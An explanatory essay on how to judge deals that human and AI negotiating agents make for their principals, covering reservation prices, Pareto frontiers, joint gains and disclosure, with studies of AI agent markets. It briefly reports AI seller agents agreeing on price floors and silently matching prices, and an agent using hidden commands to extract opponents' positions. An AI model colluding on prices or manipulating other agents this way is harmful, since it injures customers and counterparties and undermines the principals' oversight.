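# Joint gains or collusion: how to judge deals that negotiating agents make for their principals

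## Principals, delegates and the value of a deal

People and firms often bargain through someone else. A manufacturer sends a purchasing manager to buy equipment, a footballer sends an agent to talk to the club, and some people have begun to send AI models. The *delegate* negotiates for the *principal*, the person or organization bound by the terms. Most of the theory applies to both human and AI delegates.

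The old problem with delegation is that the delegate learns things during the negotiation that the principal never hears, and may want things the principal does not, such as a quick finish or the other negotiator's goodwill.

The problem is harder when both sides send delegates. Suppose two delegates get on well, tell each other what their principals care about, make some concessions and agree on a draft. Good negotiators work this way, because trading information and concessions is how they find terms that leave both principals better off. But the negotiation would look much the same if the delegates had gone easy on each other or swapped a favour that the draft doesn't mention. Neither principal was there, so each has only the price, the terms and a delegate who seems pleased with them to judge whether the delegates looked for a good deal for both principals or betrayed them.

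### Why AI delegates raise the question now

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial of AI delegates in a small market for real goods. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees of the company for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent, which posted advertisements, haggled with the other agents and closed deals. Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents never went back to the employees for approval. Anthropic does not think anyone should deploy agents like this in the real world. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

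The sale of the ping-pong balls shows the limits of judging a deal from its transcript. Mikaela, an employee, had told her agent to choose itself a gift. The agent offered $3 for the balls and explained that it wanted them as a present for itself. The seller's agent was delighted that they were going to "a fellow Claude", and the sale went through. A reader who didn't know about Mikaela's instruction could think that her agent was spending her money on itself with the help of a friendly seller's agent. Her agent did mention the permission during the exchange, but it could have written the same sentence if it had made the permission up. The friendly tone also doesn't show whether $3 was a good price for the seller.

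Prices are not much easier to interpret. Anthropic ran the same market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One employee, Rowan, wanted a bicycle, and in one run his agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent, running on Opus, suggested about $75 for a worn folding bike, Rowan's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, a Haiku agent representing the same seller sold Rowan the same bike for $38. Someone who saw only one of these prices would have had no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

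Across the items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The people who did worse mostly could not tell. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 on average when Opus acted for them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance would produce fairly often. This was a small pilot among volunteers from one company, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. Still, these principals could compare the results of all four runs, which real principals never can, and it did not help them much. Worse bargaining was enough to produce these losses, without any disloyalty by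 the weaker agents.

Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". By October, according to the Financial Times, it had been consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, apparently in search of a model to copy. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, relays the newspaper's details, which come from unnamed sources. One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment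 to the newspaper. If the account is right, the people building these agents still regard how to combine loyalty to the client with decent treatment of the other side as an open design problem.

There is already evidence that competing AI agents coordinate readily when they can talk, and that they can coordinate even without a direct channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same good, with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. A price floor harms customers, but a seller whose agent joined in would have made more money, so the game does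 not show delegates betraying their principals.

As the volume of negotiations grows, it gets harder for principals to oversee their delegates by reading everything. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging layer of the economy in which agents transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight", and Anthropic thinks that dealings between agents could plausibly outnumber those that involve a human before anyone understands how to make them go well. Principals will increasingly have to judge delegates by the deals they make, which requires a way to value a deal.

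### What a deal is worth to each side

In this example, a manufacturer wants to buy a machine from a firm that makes such machines, and each sends a delegate. The delegates have to settle the price, whether delivery will be slow or fast, and whether the machine will come with an extended warranty. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Term | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
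| The machine, with slow delivery and no extended warranty | 100 | 70 |
| Fast delivery | adds 12 | adds 4 |
| Extended warranty | adds 3 | adds 9 |

The value column shows how much money each item is worth to the buyer, regardless of the price the buyer pays. Fast delivery might be worth 12 because a production line is standing idle, and the warranty only 3 because the buyer has its own mechanics. The cost column shows what the seller must spend to provide each item.

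These figures belong to the principals, so a delegate has to learn them. The example generously assumes that each delegate knows them exactly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the first market in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, each agent chatted with its person for about five minutes and then predicted how that person would rank ten books. The agents ordered 61% of the pairs correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their people, and much less because of how they traded. According to Colliander, the researchers suggest that AI agents may need something like the licensing exams that human brokers take, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

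Now suppose that the two delegates come back with a draft. Delivery is slow, the warranty is included, and the price is 88.

The buyer receives a machine worth 100 and a warranty worth 3, and pays 88:

100 + 3 − 88 = 15

The seller receives 88, and spends 70 on the machine and 9 on the warranty:

88 − 70 − 9 = 9

So the draft is worth 15 to the buyer and 9 to the seller, or 24 to the two together. That total is the buyer's value minus the seller's costs (103 − 79 = 24). The price affects only how the two principals divide the total, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

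### Alternatives, reservation prices and the bargaining range

Whether 15 is good for the buyer depends on what the buyer could get elsewhere. A principal's *alternative to agreement* is the best it can do if this negotiation ends without a deal. Negotiation textbooks usually call this the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

In the example, the buyer's alternative would give it a gain of 10 and the seller's would give it a gain of 8, measured in the same way as the 15 and the 9. The buyer might have found a lesser machine that is worth 85 to it and costs 75. The seller might have another customer who would take the plain machine at 78 in this buyer's place, leaving 8 after costs of 70. Under the draft, the buyer gains 15 − 10 = 5 more than it would from its alternative, and the seller gains 9 − 8 = 1 more.

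The alternative determines the *reservation price*, the worst price that a principal should accept given the other terms. For the buyer this is a maximum. With slow delivery and the warranty, the buyer gets 103 in value and needs to keep at least 10 of it, so it should pay no more than

103 − 10 = 93

For the seller it is a minimum. The same package costs 79 to provide, and the seller could make 8 elsewhere, so it should accept no less than

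79 + 8 = 87

A reservation price depends on the other terms of the deal. If the draft also promised fast delivery, the buyer's reservation price would rise by 12, to 105. A delegate who treats a single number as "the most we can pay", whatever the other terms, will therefore turn down some good deals and accept some bad ones. A budget is also different from a reservation price. The $100 that Rowan's agent announced was the amount it could spend, and a ten-year-old folding bike could easily have been worth less than that to Rowan.

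The prices between the two reservation prices make up the *bargaining range*. For the draft's package it runs from 87 to 93, and any price inside it leaves both principals better off than walking away. In general, write V for the buyer's value from a package, C for the seller's cost, and b and s for what the buyer's and the seller's alternatives are worth. A price p is acceptable to both principals when

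C + s ≤ p ≤ V − b

and some such price exists only if V − C is at least b + s. In words, the deal has to create at least as much value as the two alternatives do together. Here V − C is 24 and b + s is 18. The difference of 6 is the width of the range, and it is also the whole amount that the two principals gain by dealing with each other instead of going elsewhere.

The draft price of 88 gives the buyer 5 of the 6 available in gains and the seller only 1. A suspicious seller might reasonably question its delegate about this. But an honest delegate could also end up at 88 after meeting a tougher opponent or overestimating how easily the buyer could go elsewhere, so the split alone doesn't show why the seller got so little.

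### Pareto improvements and the Pareto frontier

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one principal better off and neither worse off. Whether a change qualifies depends on the *baseline*, the outcome it is compared with. Compared with no deal, the draft is a Pareto improvement, since the buyer has 15 instead of 10 and the seller has 9 instead of 8.

Leaving both principals better off than walking away is a fairly weak test of a deal, since every price strictly between 87 and 93 passes it. Suppose the seller's delegate could have got 92, which would have left the seller with 13, but accepted 88 in return for a favour from the buyer's delegate. The seller's delegate could still truthfully report that both principals had gained compared with walking away. Whether walking away is the right comparison is a separate and important question.

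With the draft as the baseline, changing the price alone can never be a Pareto improvement. Raising the price from 88 to 90 moves the seller from 9 to 11 but the buyer from 15 to 13. Any further gain for both principals must come from the delivery date or the warranty.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible deals that cannot be improved for one principal without making the other worse off. This example has four combinations of delivery and warranty. For each combination, the two principals' gains add up to a fixed total, which the price can divide in any proportion. If one combination has a higher total than another, then for any deal on the worse combination, there is a price at which the better one leaves both principals better off. The frontier therefore consists of the combination with the highest total, at every possible price.

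The frontier includes deals at absurd prices. A deal on the frontier can leave one principal worse off than no deal would, so finding one shows that a delegate has some skill at searching, but not that the delegate is loyal. Honest delegates also often miss the frontier. The two delegates in the example missed it, because a different choice of delivery and warranty, at a suitable price, would have left both principals better off.

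## How exchange between delegates finds joint gains

The draft deal is worth 15 to the buyer and 9 to the seller. Comparing all four packages shows how much the delegates missed.

| Package | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery, warranty (the draft) | 103 | 79 | 24 |
| Slow delivery, no warranty | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Fast delivery, warranty | 115 | 83 | 32 |
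| Fast delivery, no warranty | 112 | 74 | 38 |

They picked the worst package of the four. The warranty costs the seller 9 and is worth only 3 to the buyer, so dropping it adds 6 to the total. Fast delivery costs the seller 4 and is worth 12 to the buyer, so including it adds another 8. If the delegates make both changes and set the price at 90, the buyer gets

112 − 90 = 22

and the seller gets

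90 − 74 = 16

Each principal is then 7 better off than under the draft. Any price above 83 and below 97 would be better for both than the draft, and the delegates can still argue about where in that range to settle.

But nobody at the negotiation has the whole table. The buyer's delegate knows the value column and the seller's delegate knows the cost column, so they can find the best package only by learning from each other.

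### Trading one issue for another

In moving from the draft to the better package, the buyer gives up a warranty it barely wanted and gets fast delivery, which the seller can provide cheaply. Even at the old price of 88, both principals would come out ahead, with 24 and 14. Negotiators call this kind of trade *logrolling*. It only requires that the two sides care about the issues to different degrees, so neither has to be generous.

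The management thinker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, described three ways to deal with a conflict. One side can win, the two can compromise, or they can find a solution that gives both what they want, which she called integration. In her example, she wanted the window shut in a small room in the Harvard library, and another reader wanted it open. They opened a window in the empty room next door. Neither gave anything up, because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her.

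Follett objected to compromise because it teaches people to hide what they want. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid workers were earning $8 or $9 a week, and their representatives demanded $22.40. Everyone expected the final figure to be lower, so the employers learned nothing about what the workers thought they should be paid. Her first rule for integration was to be open about what you want.

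In 1965, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who studied labour negotiations, distinguished *integrative bargaining*, the search for joint gains, from *distributive bargaining*, in which each side tries to claim as much of a fixed amount as it can. They also treated bargaining within each side as a separate process, since negotiators have to win over the people they represent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa later analysed negotiations with the mathematics of the Pareto frontier. In the 1980s, David Lax and James Sebenius then systematically explained why differences between the parties are so useful.

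Lax and Sebenius argue that negotiators often overlook the value in their differences and look for common ground instead. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, no border satisfied both. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so a demilitarized zone under the Egyptian flag gave each most of what it wanted.

Splitting every issue down the middle misses this kind of gain. Suppose the machine could also come with half the warranty and delivery halfway between slow and fast, and that values and costs scale in proportion. The buyer's value would be 100 + 6 + 1.5 = 107.5 and the seller's cost 70 + 2 + 4.5 = 76.5. The total gain would be 31, which is 7 less than the 38 available, even though the compromise looks reasonable on both issues.

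The simplest way to find the trade is to talk about priorities. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, suggests telling a contractor that on-time delivery is critical and then asking about the contractor's own main concerns. But a contractor who learns how badly the buyer needs on-time delivery may charge more for it.

Bazerman also recommends making several offers at once that are equally good for one's own side. Suppose the buyer's delegate proposes these three, each worth 20 to the buyer:

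| Offer | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery, no warranty | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Slow delivery, warranty | 83 | 20 | 4 |
| Fast delivery, no warranty | 92 | 20 | 18 |

The buyer's delegate cannot see the last column. But every offer gives the buyer 20 and the seller the rest, so the offer the seller likes best has the highest total. The seller's delegate picks fast delivery without the warranty and doesn't have to disclose any costs. The two can then haggle over the price, perhaps from 92 down to 90. The gaps between the offered prices show how much the buyer values speed and the warranty, but the offers don't show the most the buyer would pay.

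*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) treats offers that cover several issues together as a way for negotiators with little trust to reach joint gains. If the delegates had settled delivery first, then the warranty, then the price, they would have contested each issue separately, with little chance to concede on one in return for a gain on another.

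### Noticing agreement

Sometimes both principals want the same thing and their delegates don't notice. Suppose the buyer wants the machine installed at a weekend, when the factory is quiet, and the seller also prefers a weekend, when its engineers are free. If each delegate assumes that the other wants a weekday, they may settle on a weekday, or one may concede something else to get the weekend that both wanted.

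People do this in experiments. Bazerman describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues, and on two of these both sides had the same preference. Yet 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome both sides preferred on at least one of those two issues. Negotiators who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. A delegate who makes this mistake could sincerely tell the principal about a hard-won concession when the other side had wanted the same outcome.

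*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. In such an agreement, both sides accept a deal they like less than another that was readily available. People sometimes did this even when they realized that their interests were compatible, so better information does not always prevent these agreements. Still, *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early in a negotiation earned more than those who learned later.

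Thompson and Hastie also distinguished two mistakes. One is assuming that the total is fixed, so that no trade across issues can help. The other is assuming that the two sides disagree on an issue where they agree. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a delegate who is good at finding such trades may still be bad at noticing agreement.

These experiments can identify a missed gain because the experimenter sets the payoffs for both sides. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows both sides' payoffs, so most lose-lose agreements probably go unnoticed.

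Principals can also block joint gains. In a 1990 study that Bazerman describes, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer correctly attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. Some suspicion is reasonable, because people rarely propose terms that hurt them. But a good trade also helps whoever proposes it, so a principal who distrusts every idea from the other side will reject joint gains along with bad deals.

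### Contingent terms

Two sides can also disagree about the future. Lax and Sebenius give the example of an entrepreneur who wants to sell her company and expects it to grow quickly, while the buyer doubts it. No fixed price suits both. The buyer can instead offer an earn-out, which pays a fixed sum now and a further sum later if the company does well. The entrepreneur values the later payment highly because she expects to receive it, and the buyer can promise it at little expected cost because the buyer doubts it will ever come due.

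The same thing could happen with the machine. Suppose the seller is 90% sure that the machine will reach a promised output in the buyer's factory, and the buyer puts the chance at only 60%. The delegates add a clause under which the seller refunds 10 if the machine falls short. By its own forecast, the buyer expects to receive

0.4 × 10 = 4

while the seller expects to pay

0.1 × 10 = 1

If the price rises by 2.5 in exchange for the refund, each side expects to be 1.5 better off. In general, a refund of R creates an expected joint gain of R × (q − r), where q is the buyer's estimate of the chance of a shortfall and r is the seller's.

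This joint gain is a bit odd, because the refund clause only moves money between the principals. If the machine works, the seller is 2.5 ahead, and if it falls short, the buyer is 7.5 ahead. Fast delivery raises the principals' combined wealth whatever happens, but the refund makes each principal better off only according to its own forecast, and the two forecasts cannot both be right.

Contingent terms can still create real value. An earn-out may save a good sale, and the entrepreneur's willingness to accept one may reassure the buyer about the company. A refund gives the seller a reason to make sure the machine works. It also moves risk to the seller, which helps if the seller has many customers and can absorb a loss of 10 more easily than the buyer. Lax and Sebenius write that the two sides can also gain from differences in patience, with the impatient side taking most of the early money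 and the patient side getting more in total over a longer period. They warn that an earn-out needs suitable incentives and monitoring. Likewise, the buyer should not be able to collect the refund of 10 by running the machine badly.

### Terms from outside the original list

The delegates can add issues to the ones they started with. Suppose the seller would like other customers to see the machine in use. The buyer would lose time worth 1 by hosting a few visits, and the seller would gain 5, so adding the visits raises the total from 38 to 42. The seller can compensate the buyer with a lower price. In Bazerman's example, a client and a technology consulting firm discuss referral incentives alongside the consulting contract.

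Legal settlements sometimes produce joint gains through exchange. In *Disputing Through Agents*, a 1994 article on lawyers and their clients, Gilson and Mnookin point out that a defendant may settle by handing over a property that the plaintiff values more than the defendant does, when a judge could only have awarded damages.

Delegates sometimes arrange such extras informally. An informal arrangement can serve both principals, though the same opening lets delegates arrange favours for themselves.

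### Improving a deal after signing

If the two firms sign the draft before anyone thinks of the better package, they can still look for it afterward. Raiffa (1985) named this step in *Post-settlement settlements*. As Bazerman describes it, the two sides hire a third party to search for an agreement better for both, and either side can veto the result and return to the original contract.

In the example, the third party could ask each firm privately for its figures and then propose fast delivery without the warranty at 90. Both firms would gain 7, so neither would have a reason to veto it. If the third party proposed the same package at 82, the seller would refuse, because it would get 8 instead of the 9 it already had.

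The signed deal gives both principals a fallback, so being open about priorities is safer than it was before. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler version with no third party, in which the two sides pause before carrying out the agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it.

The procedure also has weaknesses. A delegate who expects a second round may hold something back in the first, and few delegates will want a process that could show their principal how much they missed.

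### Why a client may cooperate better through a lawyer

Most of these methods require some openness, which is risky when the other side may not return it. Gilson and Mnookin argue that delegates can sometimes solve this problem for their principals.

They start with two litigants, Able and Baker, who have no lawyers and want a judge to divide $100 between them. Each has some information that would help the other. Each can disclose everything or hide the unfavourable part, and if one hides it, the other has to spend $15 to force some of it out. The results in dollars are as follows, with Able's first:

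| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | 50, 50 | 15, 70 |
| Able hides | 70, 15 | 35, 35 |

If Baker discloses, Able gets $70 by hiding and $50 by disclosing. If Baker hides, Able gets $35 by hiding and $15 by disclosing. Either way, Able does better by hiding, and the same is true of Baker. They end up with $35 each, when they could have had $50 each if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

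A contract to cooperate would be hard to write and harder to enforce, because a judge usually can't tell whether someone has disclosed everything. Treating the lawsuit as a series of smaller encounters doesn't help much, because neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last encounter, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

Now suppose some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating, and clients must reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins. A client who chose a cooperative lawyer and faces an aggressive one, whom Gilson and Mnookin call a gladiator, can switch for free. After that, nobody can change lawyers. These rules make it safe for Able to choose a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, both get $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able switches to one too and gets $35, the same as if Able had started with a gladiator.

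The argument depends on the lawyer refusing if the client later asks them to make an important document disappear. Gilson and Mnookin think reputation can ensure this. Clients pay more for a lawyer whom the other side trusts, and the lawyer would lose that extra income by cheating. The lawyer has reason to protect the reputation as long as it is worth more to them than anything the client would pay them to cheat. The opposing lawyer only has to notice the misconduct and tell colleagues, not prove it in court.

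Real litigation meets some of these conditions fairly well. A plaintiff's lawyer has to sign the complaint, and changing lawyers costs little at the start but much more once the client has paid the first one to learn the case. But a client may rely on the cooperative lawyer to find out what kind of lawyer the other side has hired. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin, a lawyer who honestly reports that the other side has hired a gladiator will lose the job.

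Gilson and Mnookin also worry that the two lawyers might conspire against both clients by fighting too much, because a longer case brings both lawyers higher fees. Each client relies mainly on their own lawyer to notice misconduct by the other, so this protection fails if both lawyers take part. Delegates who fight each other can therefore betray their principals together, as friendly ones can. A client who provides much of a lawyer's income may also pressure the lawyer to stop cooperating.

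Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the clients' part of the argument on 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and one followed whatever mixture of moves the student specified in advance. Two cooperative agents earned $5 for each student, and two uncooperative agents earned $3. When a cooperative agent met an uncooperative one, the student with the uncooperative agent got $7 and the other got $1.

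Forty students had to keep the agent they first chose, and only 17.5% of them chose the cooperative one. The other 46 played under Gilson and Mnookin's rules, which let students who had chosen the cooperative agent switch if their opponent had not. In this group, 76.1% chose the cooperative agent, and 80.4% of moves were cooperative, compared with 39.0% in the first group. Nine students who chose the cooperative agent learned that their opponent had not, and all nine switched.

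This is good evidence that people will choose cooperative delegates when doing so is safe. But the experiment made it very safe, because the agents were fixed rules with no interests of their own, everyone knew exactly how they would behave, and switching was free. The students' choices therefore don't show whether real lawyers live up to their reputations. Real delegates also have to work out which packages create value, and a cooperative delegate can be bad at that.

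### How well AI delegates find joint gains

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks for AI agents. The agents rent apartments, order food, book rides and buy goods online, and they negotiate both the price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length. As in the machine example, the price only divides the total gain, and the other terms determine how large it is. Five models each played both buyers and sellers.

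The agents nearly always agreed on something. No model ran out of time in more than 8.2% of tasks, and the average negotiation ended within seven rounds. But on average the deals captured only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain, depending on the model. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's deals, 21.2% were on the Pareto frontier or within five percentage points of it, compared with 14.5% of GPT-5.4's. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both near the frontier and reasonably even, which at the frontier means a split no more lopsided than about 72 to 28.

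In the machine example, the two alternatives are worth 18 together, so the best package offers 20 more than walking away. The draft achieves only 6 of those 20, or 30%. On average, the AI agents did quite a bit better than the delegates who wrote the draft.

The test's design may explain some of the shortfall. Many tasks had several buyers or sellers, so an agent could lose value by dealing with the wrong partner. The agents also had instructions to keep their preferences confidential, which makes trades harder to find. Each agent wrote private notes with its guesses about the other side's tactics and lowest or highest price. When the researchers removed these notes from one model, its score in one-to-one bargaining fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100. The three best models in the test date from early 2026, and the other two are older. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates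 will probably soon be out of date.

Instructions also make a large difference. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and played about 120,000 negotiations against one another. In one scenario, they could bargain only over the price of a chair. A rental and a job offer involved several issues, so the agents could make trades between them.

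The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance. In negotiations with several issues, warm agents created more value because they reached a deal more often. When they did reach a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the value created, and warm agents claimed less of it for their own side. Dominant agents that reached a deal claimed more value and created less. A friendly tone therefore helps delegates reach a deal, but it is little evidence that they have found a good trade.

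Preparation seems to matter more. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to work through its goals, the value of each item, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. One entry can't show which part of the preparation helped. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for how opponents felt afterwards.

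People may also stop a good AI negotiator from finding joint gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the chips and could make only structured offers, such as seven red chips for three green. Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" recommended moves, a "coach" commented on the player's plan, and a "delegate" made moves for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn.

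In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the advisor by 0.6, and the coach by 2.6. The result for the delegate is suggestive at best, because after a correction for testing three kinds of help, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to do better when others in their group could use it, but the evidence for this is even weaker.

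The likely reason is that the delegate proposed larger and more uneven trades, which gave more to the people who accepted them. People in the earlier study tended to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which felt fair but wasted much of the possible gain. Players who consulted the advisor sent its offer unchanged only 70.6% of the time, and their edits may have removed some of the best trades. Even so, 44% of participants wanted the advisor if they played again, and only 19% wanted the delegate. Many of them valued keeping control, but the trades that created the most value could look unfair to someone counting chips.

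## Disclosure between delegates

The delegates can get from the draft to the better package only if one of them reveals something. The buyer's delegate might mention that delivery matters more than the warranty, or the seller's delegate might admit that the seller can easily deliver faster. But a delegate who wanted to betray its principal would also start by revealing something. A principal who hears that the delegates talked openly therefore needs to know what its own delegate disclosed and what it got in return.

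### Priorities, amounts and limits

Suppose the buyer's delegate says only that fast delivery matters more to the buyer than the warranty. The seller's delegate, who knows the seller's costs, can then offer fast delivery instead of the warranty at the same price. They now have the best of the four packages without either having mentioned a figure. The buyer's reservation price for this package is 112 − 10 = 102 and the seller's is 74 + 8 = 82, so any price between 82 and 102 leaves both principals better off than their alternatives.

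Even with a ranking, the seller's delegate can't tell whether to include the warranty as well as fast delivery, because that depends on whether the buyer values the warranty at more than the 9 it costs. The seller's delegate could find out by offering the warranty for an extra 10 and seeing whether the buyer's delegate turns it down.

The buyer's delegate could save time by stating the amounts, 12 for speed and 3 for the warranty, but the seller's delegate could use them to bargain for a higher price. Suppose the two were about to agree on slow delivery without the warranty at 80, which would leave the buyer with 20 and the seller with 10. A seller's delegate who knows that speed is worth 12 can ask for 11 more to provide it. At 91, the buyer gets 21 and the seller gets 17. Fast delivery adds 8 to the total, and 7 of it goes to the seller.

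Revealing the reservation price is more dangerous, and it doesn't help anyone find a better package. The best package depends on how value and cost change from one package to another, which nobody can work out from the number 102. A seller's delegate who hears that number can simply ask for 101. The buyer then gets

112 − 101 = 11

and the seller gets

101 − 74 = 27

This deal is on the Pareto frontier and both principals do better than they would elsewhere, but the seller gets 19 of the 20 in available gains. The buyer would have been better off with the clumsy draft, which left it with 15. The figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the buyer's delegate colluded or just disclosed too much.

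Revealing a reservation price occasionally makes sense. Suppose the seller won't accept less than 100 because another customer has made it a very good offer, and its delegate is about to leave because it believes no price could suit both sides. The buyer's delegate could save the deal by revealing that the buyer can pay up to 102. The buyer would lose little, because the two limits are only 2 apart.

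Even a ranking can give away more than the delegate intends. If the buyer insists on speed, the seller may guess that a production line is standing idle and that the buyer can't wait for another supplier. Rankings can also be false. The buyer's delegate could pretend to want the warranty badly, then give it up in return for a discount.

### The negotiator's dilemma

Negotiators need to be open to create value, but openness makes it easier for the other side to claim most of that value. Lax and Sebenius called this the *negotiator's dilemma* in 1986. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* treats it as a problem of information. Its model predicts that experienced negotiators will beat naive ones at competitive bargaining, especially when they know the other side's preferences and the incentives are high.

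A few assumed prices illustrate the dilemma in the machine example. If both delegates are open, they find the best package and settle at 90. If only one is open, they still find that package, but the guarded delegate learns the other's reservation price and gets a price 1 short of it. If both are guarded, they end up with the draft. Each cell lists the buyer's gain first.

| | Seller's delegate is open | Seller's delegate is guarded |
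|---|---|---|
| Buyer's delegate is open | 22, 16 | 11, 27 |
| Buyer's delegate is guarded | 29, 9 | 15, 9 |

Able and Baker had much the same problem in their lawsuit. Neither principal can lose by sending a guarded delegate, so both will probably send one and get a total of 24, when they could have had 38.

The table overstates the problem because it covers only cases where the delegates reveal everything or nothing. A delegate can reveal its principal's priorities without revealing the reservation price, which is the worst price the principal would accept. One way to do this is to make several offers at once that are equally good for the principal, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation also recommends. After the delegates choose a package, though, they still have to agree on a price, and neither has much reason to be honest about its principal's reservation price.

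### Why private limits can prevent a good deal

If both delegates exaggerate, they may wrongly conclude that no price suits both principals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can always prevent this.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and a single object that they cannot divide. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each has a positive probability density over some interval. The insides of the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. Both people are risk-neutral, money is worth the same to them with or without the object, and no outsider contributes any. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

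- transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does
- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to it
- make honesty each side's best strategy when the other side is honest

The theorem requires honesty, but it covers haggling, in which people bluff, as well as sealed offers and confidential mediators. For any haggling game in which both sides play their best strategies, one can imagine a broker who asks each side for its true value in confidence and then does the bluffing for them. Neither side gains by lying to this broker, who already bluffs as well as they could.

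Suppose that a buyer and a seller each value an object at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the seller values the object at $50 and the buyer values it at $60, the seller asks for $58.33 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they miss a sale that would have produced a joint gain of $10.

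In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure has a higher expected total gain. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but those sales have the least to gain, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible total. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to put in $16.67 on average, as much as the average gain from trade.

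The result has exceptions. If every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does, a fixed price between the two groups' values always works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller values the object at $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at $0 or $3, with each value equally likely. They should trade only if the values are $1 and $3, which is the only case in which both would accept a fixed price of $2. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

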